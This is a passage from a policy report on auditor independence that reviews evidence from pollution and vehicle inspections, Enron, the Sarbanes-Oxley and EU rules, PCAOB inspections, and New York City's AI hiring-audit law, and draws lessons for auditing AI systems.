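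When a rival firm opened, cars became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass the whole inspection at existing firms. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firms rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%. Firms began to pass more cars at least six months before the rival opened, apparently to build a reputation for being lenient.

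Ending a monopoly had the biggest effect, and further competitors added little. This would explain the small effect in New York, where most of the damage had probably occurred before Bennett and colleagues began measuring. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many testing firms, despite other evidence of cheating there.

They recommend giving each area to a single firm, chosen by competitive tender, or assigning drivers to particular stations. Both options stop drivers from choosing a station that is more likely to pass them. The only measured benefit of competition was faster service. Inspections took 26% less time, and some of that may have come from skipping steps. The case for monopoly is weaker where auditors need an incentive to keep improving their methods, which vehicle-testing stations mostly don't.

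### When the audit takes skill

The evidence from pollution and vehicle tests matters even though the tests are simple, because a simple test leaves an auditor fewer excuses and auditors manipulated these anyway. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. Auditors who will misreport a number that someone else can measure again are unlikely to be more honest when the criteria are vague.

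The stronger objection to applying the remedies to AI audits is that Gujarat's reform depended on repeat measurements that could show an auditor to be wrong. A second evaluator can rerun a fixed set of tests on the same version of an AI model, but may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Paying auditors to match a second opinion on such questions could reward them for guessing what the other evaluator will say.

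Random assignment in Gujarat also sacrificed little expertise, because any licensed firm could measure the pollutants. In a more complicated audit, the assigned firm may know much less than the one the client would have chosen. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years when they need time to learn about a client. This would preserve some of that knowledge but also give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

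The possible gain from making auditors more independent depends on how much they were hiding before. Gujarat's auditors reported only about a third of violations, so even a large loss of skill would have been worth accepting for honest reports. Most studies of listed companies find little harm when auditors also consult for the companies they audit, so those auditors may be hiding much less.

Few of these studies can show whether competence matters, because the auditors' skills were the same in both conditions or hardly mattered. Inspections of working conditions at suppliers' factories are an exception, since an inspector has to notice forged time sheets or workers who have been coached. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) examined nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when their teams had less training or experience, which suggests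 that competence matters. They also reported fewer when the factory, rather than the company buying its goods, paid for the audit, and when an auditor had inspected the same factory before, which suggests that independence matters too.

The inspectors were not assigned at random, and some factories with few reported violations may have been better run. Still, returning inspectors in this sample reported fewer violations, which is some evidence against the argument that familiarity with a client improves an audit because the inspector knows where to look.

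## What happened when governments restricted consulting and inspected audit firms

Governments have mostly let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors, rather than assigning auditors as the Gujarat researchers did. They have limited what auditors can sell to the companies they audit and have sent inspectors to check the audits. There is fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits. The evidence for consulting bans is weaker, mainly because the bans took effect for all listed companies at once, alongside many other changes.

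### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $52 million, including $27 million for consulting, according to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*, which takes its figures from the Wall Street Journal. Enron was Andersen's second-largest American client.

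Andersen knew about some of the problems. It had proposed corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts that added up to nearly half of that year's net income, but it let Enron leave them out as "immaterial". Andersen listed high-priority reporting risks for Enron's audit committee in presentations from May 1999 and May 2000, which are among the exhibits in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-511*. In February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, who was earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. Fox News (2015) reports that Andersen estimated the fees could reach $100 million a year, judged that it could manage the risks, and decided to keep Enron as a client.

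So Andersen failed at least partly in its reporting. In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (Accountancy Age, 2002), the firm defended itself by blaming Enron's risky business decisions and said it had communicated fully with the audit committee. But investors never saw those communications, only a clean audit opinion.

The Enron case doesn't separate the effect of consulting fees from that of audit fees, though people often cite it as proof that consulting corrupts auditors. Andersen was earning $25 million a year from the audit alone, so a ban on consulting would have removed about half of its income from Enron and left it with a strong reason to keep the client happy. Enron is also a single case, and most of the many other companies that paid their auditors more for advice than for audits in 2000 didn't collapse. The $100 million estimate is better evidence for the narrower idea that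 auditors respond to the fees they hope to earn, which Causholli and colleagues later tested.

Andersen's size didn't protect its independence either. Enron's fees were less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so on DeAngelo's reasoning it had far more to lose from a scandal than from angering Enron. But Enron was a very important client for the Houston office, which ran the audit. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm gave up its American licences in 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes, but by then other firms had bought most of the business. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*, 28,000 Andersen employees lost their jobs.

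### What the American and European rules ban

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bans auditors from selling eight kinds of service to listed companies they audit, and lets the audit regulator ban others (15 U.S.C. § 78j-1). The European Union adopted a longer list in 2014 for auditors of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

| | United States, 2002 | European Union, 2014 |
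|---|---|---|
| Systems and controls | Bans designing or installing financial information systems | Bans this, and also designing internal controls over financial information |
| Tax services | Allowed with approval | Mostly banned, but countries may allow some that barely affect the accounts |
| Other banned services | Bookkeeping, valuation, actuarial work, internal audit, management, human resources, investment services, unrelated legal and expert work | Bookkeeping, payroll, valuation, internal audit, management decisions, legal advocacy, financing, share dealing, some recruiting |
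| Services not on the list | Audit committee must approve in advance | Audit committee must approve after assessing the threats |
| Limit on fees for permitted services | None | 70% of the average audit fee |
| Change of lead partner | After five years | After seven years |
| Change of audit firm | Not required | After ten years, with possible extensions |

In the United States, the audit committee also hires, pays and oversees the auditor. Its members must be independent directors who take no consulting fees from the company. This moves the choice of auditor from the managers towards the investors. In Mayhew and Pike's laboratory markets, giving investors that choice reduced breaches of independence, although directors are closer to the managers than those investors were. The committee can approve a non-audit service late only if the company didn't realise at the time that it was one and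 such services come to no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year. Companies must tell investors which services the committee approved.

The American ban covers services that an auditor provides "contemporaneously with the audit". On the wording of the Act, a firm that finished building a company's accounting system last year could therefore become its auditor this year and review its own work. The EU closed part of this gap. Its ban on designing controls and financial systems also covers the year before the audited period, under an official correction to the regulation.

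The EU's fee cap takes effect once an auditor has sold permitted services to the same client for three years in a row. If the audit fees in those years were €1.0 million, €1.2 million and €1.1 million, the average is €1.1 million, and the auditor can charge at most 70% of that, or €770,000, for other services in the fourth year. Services that the law requires don't count toward the cap. A higher audit fee raises the limit, because the cap applies to the ratio of other fees to audit fees. Ghosh and colleagues consider that ratio the wrong measure of temptation.

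A separate rule deals with dependence on one client. If a client has provided more than 15% of the audit firm's income for three years running, the firm must tell the client's audit committee, which has to consider having another auditor review the work. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the firm can continue for up to two more years.

The EU also distinguishes conflicts that an auditor can manage from those it can't. When a member of the auditor's network sells a banned service to a client's subsidiary outside the EU, safeguards may be enough if the service is valuation or legal work. But the regulation considers bookkeeping, taking part in management decisions, and designing controls or financial systems "incapable of mitigation by any safeguards". A firm that designs an AI developer's safety controls and then audits them has a conflict that safeguards can't fix.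 Some AI laws now borrow from these rules.

### Why the bans are hard to evaluate

A simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 can't show what the American ban achieved, because the same Act also created a public audit regulator, gave audit committees control over hiring auditors, made executives certify their companies' accounts, and required reports on internal controls. Auditors had also just seen one of their largest competitors collapse. The ban applied to every listed company, so there was no similar group of companies without it to compare them with.

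The best evidence about the banned services therefore comes from before the ban, in Kinney and colleagues' study of restatements. That study gives little support for a ban, but as explained earlier, restatements are a poor test of self-review.

Differences between European countries might eventually provide better evidence, because each country can lengthen the banned list and relax parts of it, but several changes took effect together there too. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* examines the effects of rotation, the banned list and the fee cap. It lists the reform's four objectives as more transparency for investors, more independent auditors, more competition in a market dominated by the Big Four, and stronger supervision across the EU. The independence and competition objectives conflict, because every rule that disqualifies a firm for lacking independence also leaves a company with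 fewer firms to choose from.

### Replacing the auditor

Forced rotation limits how long an auditor can expect to earn money from one client, which reduces the profit it would lose by reporting a problem. A competitor will also eventually look at the same accounts and may find what the old auditor hid. In the EU, a company must change its audit firm after ten years, but countries can extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old auditor can't return for four years.

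The main argument against rotation is that a new auditor doesn't know the client. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud in American companies' accounts was more likely during an auditor's first three years with a client, and no evidence that it was more likely after a long tenure. But these companies had chosen when to change auditors, and a company with something to hide may be more likely to switch.

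Italy is a better test because it has required listed companies to rotate audit firms since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged about 16% less. Their later fees more than made up for the discount. DeAngelo predicted this pattern, but Barua and colleagues found no such discount in the United States. The audited accounts were of lower quality in the new auditor's first three years than in later ones.

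Under a nine-year limit, an auditor would spend a third of its time in this weaker period. Rotation could still be worthwhile if it prevented a few disasters, even if that barely changed average accounting quality. But rotation doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Gujarat already replaced its pollution auditors every three years, and they still hid about two-thirds of the violations.

In AI, an auditor might need a year to understand a developer's systems, which may have changed substantially by then. Replacing only the lead partner, as American law requires in financial audits, preserves more knowledge than replacing the whole firm, but it doesn't reduce the firm's financial interest in the client.

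### How the firms rebuilt their consulting businesses

Around the time of Enron, most of the big audit firms left consulting. Ernst & Young (EY) sold its consulting business to Capgemini in 2000, KPMG listed its consulting business on the stock market in 2001, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) sold its to IBM in 2002. Deloitte planned a separation but abandoned it. Within about a decade, the other three were building new consulting businesses. PwC bought Booz & Company in 2014, a year after Deloitte bought the strategy firm Monitor.

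The rules allowed this because they cover only services to a firm's own audit clients. If four firms of equal size each audit a quarter of the large companies, each can still sell any kind of advice to the other three-quarters. Firms give up far less this way than if they stopped consulting, and the arrangement may be a good compromise if the only concern is bias towards a client. It also lets firms keep technical experts on staff. But as noted earlier, it may do nothing about distraction.

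Independence restrictions also leave companies with fewer auditors to choose from. Suppose only the Big Four can audit a particular multinational. One is its current auditor, another runs its internal audit, and a third is installing its finance system. If the company wants or needs to change auditors, only the fourth firm can bid, unless the company ends one of the other contracts well in advance. Companies complain to regulators about this problem. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that the chairman of one company and a member of its audit committee said independence restrictions left them with no choice of auditor.

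The Big Four audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value. The loss of Andersen increased this concentration, but it isn't clear that the reforms of 2002 did. *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, by Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues, finds that the Big Four's share of all audit fees was stable from 2003 to 2023. They lost a lot of market share among companies listed on Nasdaq or traded over the counter, but the largest clients account for more of the total fees. Kitto, Lamoreaux and Williams (2020), in *The Quality of Audit Firms Entering the Public Company Audit Market*, count 388 firms that entered the market between 2004 and 2017 and had never audited a public company before. Most of them were not a realistic alternative to the Big Four for a multinational.

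### Separating audit from consulting

In January 2018, the British construction and outsourcing company Carillion collapsed less than a year after KPMG had approved its accounts. Britain's competition authority later recommended separating audit from consulting within the Big Four. In 2020, the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published principles for doing so and gave the firms until June 2024 to comply.

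This arrangement, called operational separation, leaves each firm as one partnership. The audit practice gets its own profit and loss account and its own board. Most of the board's members come from outside the firm. When auditors use the firm's tax or technology experts, the audit practice has to pay a fair price for them. Audit partners' total pay shouldn't stay above what the audit practice earns, so that consulting profits can't subsidise their pay year after year.

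In principle this reform should reduce distraction, since the managers of the audit practice have no consulting projects to look after. It also weakens a partner's personal reason to sell advice. Some conflict remains because the firm as a whole still profits from both businesses, and they share a name. There isn't yet a good test of whether the reform improves audits, because it applied to all four firms over the same few years, while the regulator was also demanding other improvements.

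In September 2022, EY's leaders agreed to ask the partners to vote on splitting off most of the consulting business as a separate listed company. Independence rules were part of the reason. EY audited several large technology companies, including Amazon and Google's parent company, so it couldn't go into business with them as a consultant. The split would have freed the consultants to do so.

The vote never took place because the leaders of EY's American firm, by far the largest in the network, refused to go ahead in April 2023, and EY abandoned the plan. The main dispute was over how many tax specialists would stay with the auditors. American audit partners worried that they would have too few specialists for complicated audits and would lose the income those specialists brought in.

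The objections to EY's proposed split are some evidence that audit-only firms would have trouble paying for specialists, since the people objecting knew the business well. But they were also negotiating over how to divide a very profitable firm, so they had a reason to exaggerate what the audit side needed. The dispute was about which business would own the specialists, and an audit firm can also hire outside experts for particular jobs. EY's failure shows that it is hard to break up an established firm, but starting a new audit-only firm is a different task.

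Outside investors could also pay for specialists. Ho reports that accounting firms are increasingly receiving private equity investment, which gives them money for new technology. However, an investor may also own stakes in companies that the accounting firm audits, so this funding replaces one threat to independence with another.

### Inspecting the auditors

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act replaced this with a public regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). PCAOB inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. They choose some of the firm's audits, check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their conclusions, and publish a report.

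In the reporting condition, a ban on consulting reduces C, the profit the auditor would lose by reporting a problem. Inspection increases e, the chance that someone catches an auditor who keeps quiet, and it works even when the audit fee is the main reason to keep quiet. Inspection can also help auditors find more problems, because an auditor who skips tests risks public criticism.

*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken the PCAOB's rules, and they did worse in peer reviews and inspections. Their former clients then became more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from their new auditor. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections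 had improved audits by driving out bad auditors.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu repeated the test in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, using discretionary accruals and restatements. They did not find that the departing firms did worse audits than the small firms that replaced them. Neither result is decisive, because accruals, restatements and going-concern opinions all have the weaknesses described earlier. DeFond and Lennox also judged firms partly by whether they followed the regulator's rules, and a small firm may audit well even if its paperwork is bad. It is plausible but unproven that the reform removed weak auditors.

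The evidence from foreign auditors is stronger. The PCAOB must inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, including auditors based abroad, but some foreign governments didn't let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that didn't. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began.

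This comparison avoids the biggest problem with studies of consulting, because neither the auditor nor its client decided whether a government would admit American inspectors. Countries that refused could still have differed from the rest in ways that only began to matter after 2003. But the effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so the benefit of having any supervision at all can't fully explain it.

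After the PCAOB first inspected foreign auditors, the audits that its inspectors couldn't see also improved. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found this in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, by studying the auditors' clients across 55 countries that weren't listed in the United States and so were outside the PCAOB's reach. The threat of an inspection wasn't enough to explain the improvement. Perhaps the auditors learned something from the inspectors, or changed procedures that they used for all their clients.

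### Did investors notice?

A common complaint about inspections is that auditors just spend more time on documentation. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether investors put more trust in companies' profits once the PCAOB had inspected the auditor. They measured how much share prices react when profits differ from analysts' forecasts:

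abnormal return = α + ERC × earnings surprise + ε

The abnormal return is the change in a company's share price over the three days around its earnings announcement, minus the change in the market. The earnings surprise is the actual profit per share minus the median forecast. The earnings response coefficient (ERC) measures how strongly the share price reacts to the earnings surprise. The studies of specialists and consulting fees also used it as a sign of investors' trust.

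The PCAOB began limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and full inspections in 2004. Companies end their financial years in different months, so their first accounts under the new system came out at different times. Gipper and colleagues compared American companies with foreign companies whose shares also traded in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB wasn't yet inspecting. The earnings response coefficient (ERC) of the American companies rose by almost 20% relative to the others. At that rate, an earnings surprise that used to move a share price by 2% would now move it by nearly 2.4%. The increase became statistically significant after the PCAOB published its first reports and grew after the full inspections.

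The evidence suggests that the inspections reassured investors, rather than something else in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The effect was even stronger among companies exempt from the Act's audits of internal controls, and it wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients, where investors most needed reassurance. The researchers also studied the smaller audit firms, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years. Companies whose auditor was inspected early saw their ERC rise before those whose auditor was inspected later, and few other parts of the Act took effect in those years.

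The study measures investors' trust, which could rise without audits improving. It can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the new penalties and standards that came with them, and it doesn't weigh the benefits against the costs. Gipper was a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, although the PCAOB didn't fund the work. Still, Lamoreaux used different measures and a different comparison group and also found that audits improved, so the investors probably had good reason for their confidence.

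The evidence for consulting bans is weaker than the evidence for inspection. A government that could adopt only one of the two policies would do better to choose inspection, at least for the milder conflicts. But the evidence doesn't show that inspection alone would make it safe to let auditors review their own work, because the inspected auditors were all subject to rules on consulting too. Researchers have not observed a market with good inspectors and no independence rules.

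### The American inspectors in 2026

The PCAOB has become a weaker regulator since these studies. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish it in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the proposal. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, but the SEC still has to approve it (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August, the PCAOB was planning to close its office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

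The Big Four's inspection results have improved sharply. Inspectors found serious shortages of evidence in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024, and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% over the last three years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that the Big Four's rate would have been 14% to 17% in 2025 if the earlier trend had continued, and puts the odds of such a large one-year fall by chance at 1 in 14,000.

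The auditors may have improved, or the regulator may have become more lenient. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report in private, and the board can then change it. The blogger suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, partly because the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. The blogger admits that this is speculation, and outsiders can't check it because the law keeps most of the process secret. Outsiders would have the same problem interpreting the results of a regulator of AI auditors that published only its final conclusions.

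The PCAOB also plans to focus its inspections less on individual audits and more on each firm's quality-control system, the procedures a firm uses to keep its audits up to standard. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has said this may be tougher on firms, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*. But in June the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The studies by Lamoreaux and by Gipper and colleagues concern inspectors who reopened individual audits, so they offer little evidence about how well the new approach will work.

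The SEC is also reviewing the independence rules. Hohl denies that the agency wants to weaken them and says it is checking whether they still suit a market with private equity owners and AI tools. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that he has also said the PCAOB doesn't need independence rules of its own. The list of banned services is part of the Sarbanes–Oxley statute, so only Congress can repeal it.

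## Commercial AI audits and certificates in practice

Many firms that sell AI audits also sell advice, software or training, sometimes to the companies they audit. The fullest record of their work comes from New York City, which has required yearly audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Some of the published audits contain basic errors, and the city's independence rule doesn't mention consulting. But hardly anyone has measured how many problems AI auditors miss, so this record can't show whether selling advice makes their audits worse.

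### What else the auditors sell

The Big Four accounting firms sell AI assurance alongside large consulting businesses that help companies choose and install AI. Smaller accounting firms also sell both. Schneider Downs' *AI Audit Services* advertises "independent" assessments that include bias tests, governance reviews and checks against laws and standards. The same service includes a corrective action plan, and the firm offers to take clients "from assessment to implementation and continuous improvement". Helping to implement a system creates a self-review threat if the firm later audits that system.

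Specialist start-ups also combine auditing with other services. BABL AI audits and certifies AI systems, consults on responsible AI and teaches online courses, according to *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025). Its founder spoke in favour of the California bill, which would create a state register of AI auditors.

Some auditors also sell software. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that helps employers comply with New York's law. Their company, Eticas, based it on its own bias-auditing framework. Software like this can make audits cheaper and more consistent. But an auditor who uses the same method as the client's software will probably miss the same problems. For example, if the software wrongly leaves out some applicants, the auditor may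 leave them out too.

These descriptions show what the firms offer, but not how good their audits are, how many clients buy both audits and advice, or whether the firms refuse to audit clients they have advised.

### New York's definition of an independent auditor

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that helps employers screen people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if, within the past year, the tool has had a "bias audit", which the law defines as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

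The required audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

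American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under what is called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants. An employer with this result would have to publish it but could keep using the tool, unless another law prohibited this.

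The rule requires an auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement, and it disqualifies an auditor that:

- has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, during the audit, with the tool's vendor or an employer that uses it;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

The first test has no time limit, which makes it stricter on self-review than the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. A firm that helped build a hiring tool five years ago can't audit it today. But the rule doesn't explicitly restrict other services the auditor sells to the employer or vendor. In the accountants' code, a "financial interest" means something like shares or a loan, not fees. If the phrase means the same here, an auditor could earn ten times as much from advising an employer on its data as from auditing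 its hiring tool, and still count as independent.

The rule also says nothing about skill. An auditor needs no training, experience or accreditation.

### How the auditors see their role

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners working under the law between July 2023 and January 2024 for *Auditing Work*. The paper describes four kinds of work: preparing a company for its audit, doing the audit, advising the company on how to reduce any bias, and certifying that someone had done the audit properly. Some interviewees did more than one.

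They disagreed about whether an auditor should give advice. Two people who prepared companies for audits refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should only assess. They also said that advisory work paid better than a yearly audit. Others saw no conflict between advising and auditing, and many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. In some early cases, employers had another of their departments do the audit and called it independent. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, since a company's staff have an employment relationship with it.

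One auditor argued that looser independence rules would lead to better audits, because clients needed help with their data before anyone could audit them well. This is a practical version of the knowledge-spillover argument. Clients do have trouble with their data. One had no data on applicants' sex, so it assumed an even split, as in the American population. But the client could have got help with its records from a firm other than its auditor.

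Skilled auditors also struggled to get data. The law applies to employers, but the vendor that built the tool often has the data and may not want to share it. The auditor who wanted looser rules said the city's guidance on sampling was so vague that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the records that gave excellent results.

The interviews give a good picture of the pressures on auditors but can't show how common each practice is. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined. The large management consulting firms weren't doing audits under this law at the time.

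### The audits that employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited 155 students to search 391 employers' websites in late 2023 as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet these criteria. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't cover them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

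Nearly all the published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to keep them private. A discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine for not complying, which is about $550,000 a year. The published reports are therefore weak evidence of how often auditors find bias.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to early November 2024. Three of the 11 auditors identified (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This looks much worse than the earlier result partly because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted.

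Some audits contained errors that are hard to excuse in such simple work. In a few tables, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections beside it. More than half of the audits also had an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the most selected group is the benchmark. Auditors interpreted the definition of the benchmark differently, so the rule may be partly responsible for these ratios.

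Other audits had almost no chance of finding bias. The rule lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores randomly. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so every large group will have a ratio close to 1, however biased the real tool is.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. Suppose also that all 50 were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.6. If it selected them all, the true ratio is about 1.27.

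When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which unrealistically puts every unknown applicant in the same group. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could still have been below 0.8.

One auditor concluded that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. A high pass rate doesn't prove leniency, and clients may also have kept bad reports private. The researchers found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases. In almost all of them, the client used the same auditor both years, so clients seemed to have little interest in a second opinion.

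### When the state checked the city's checks

New York City has done little to catch bad audits under its AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department hadn't followed its own procedures for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

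The potential problems included the audits' quality, data and methods, and the auditors' independence, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI, which sells these audits. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to fully investigate the potential violations, so it isn't clear how many were real.

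The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Complaints are also a poor way to catch bad auditors, because a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that an auditor used random data.

The evidence from accounting suggests that inspection improves audits, but New York's experience shows that inspectors need expertise too. The comptroller's review is one of the few cases in which a second body has checked AI audits, but it checked whether the audits complied with the law, not whether the hiring tools were biased. An audit could meet every requirement and still miss serious discrimination, for example against disabled or older applicants, whom the law doesn't require auditors to consider.

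### Certificates for managing AI

Companies that want to reassure customers about AI more generally can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to deal with them, monitor the results and correct failures. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) groups the standard with guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves.

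A certificate doesn't show that a particular AI system is safe. The standard requires each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't provide a general limit. Suppose a company decides that its medical chatbot may give harmful advice in 2% of conversations, records its reasons, assigns someone to monitor the rate and responds when it rises. A certifier could find that this process meets the standard, although many hospitals would consider 2% far too high.

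Certifiers mostly review documents, interview staff and look for evidence that the company follows its procedures. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* distinguishes this indirect verification from testing a system directly. Indirect verification is more efficient when a company has a good internal audit team, but direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier has to define what its staff need to know about AI and its risks, and show that the people it assigns have that knowledge. Under the general standard, an audit team can fill gaps in its knowledge by bringing in technical experts, who work under an auditor's direction. This makes it easier to staff an audit, but the study of Taiwanese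 auditors described earlier suggests that these experts may not make up for a lead auditor who doesn't understand the subject.

The general standard is stricter on consulting than the American rules for financial auditors. A certification body can't offer management-system consulting to anyone, including companies it doesn't certify. If a related company has advised a client, the usual safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying that client. Someone who personally advised a client must also wait two years before joining its audit team. General training courses don't count as consulting, so certifiers can sell them.

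These rules deal with self-review much better than New York's do, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier, so the basic commercial conflict remains. The rules also depend on accreditation, and a firm can sell certificates without it. A customer therefore has to check who accredited the certifier as well as whether the company has a certificate.

### Combining accountants, testing and insurance

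A management system can stay the same while the AI it governs changes every month. In 2026, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a start-up, announced a joint offering that tries to address this problem for companies that sell AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). According to Desai, it combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under the AIUC-1 standard and includes new technical tests every quarter.

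In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality against criteria written by the AICPA, and signs a report on them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created the AIUC-1 standard and also sells insurance for AI agents.

This division of work combines accounting and technical skills, and few people have both. Quarterly tests also suit AI far better than New York's annual audits, because a developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. However, neither part of the offering necessarily makes up for weakness in the other. An accountant might correctly report that access to an agent is well controlled, even though the agent can still be tricked into revealing a customer's data.

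Unlike an ordinary auditor, an insurer that has to pay when an agent fails loses money if its standard is too weak, so it has a reason to want accurate tests. But it cares mainly about losses that its policies cover, and only up to their limits. If an agent harms people who never make a successful claim, the insurer loses nothing. An underwriting firm that earns commission while other insurers carry the risk would also have less to lose from a lenient standard.

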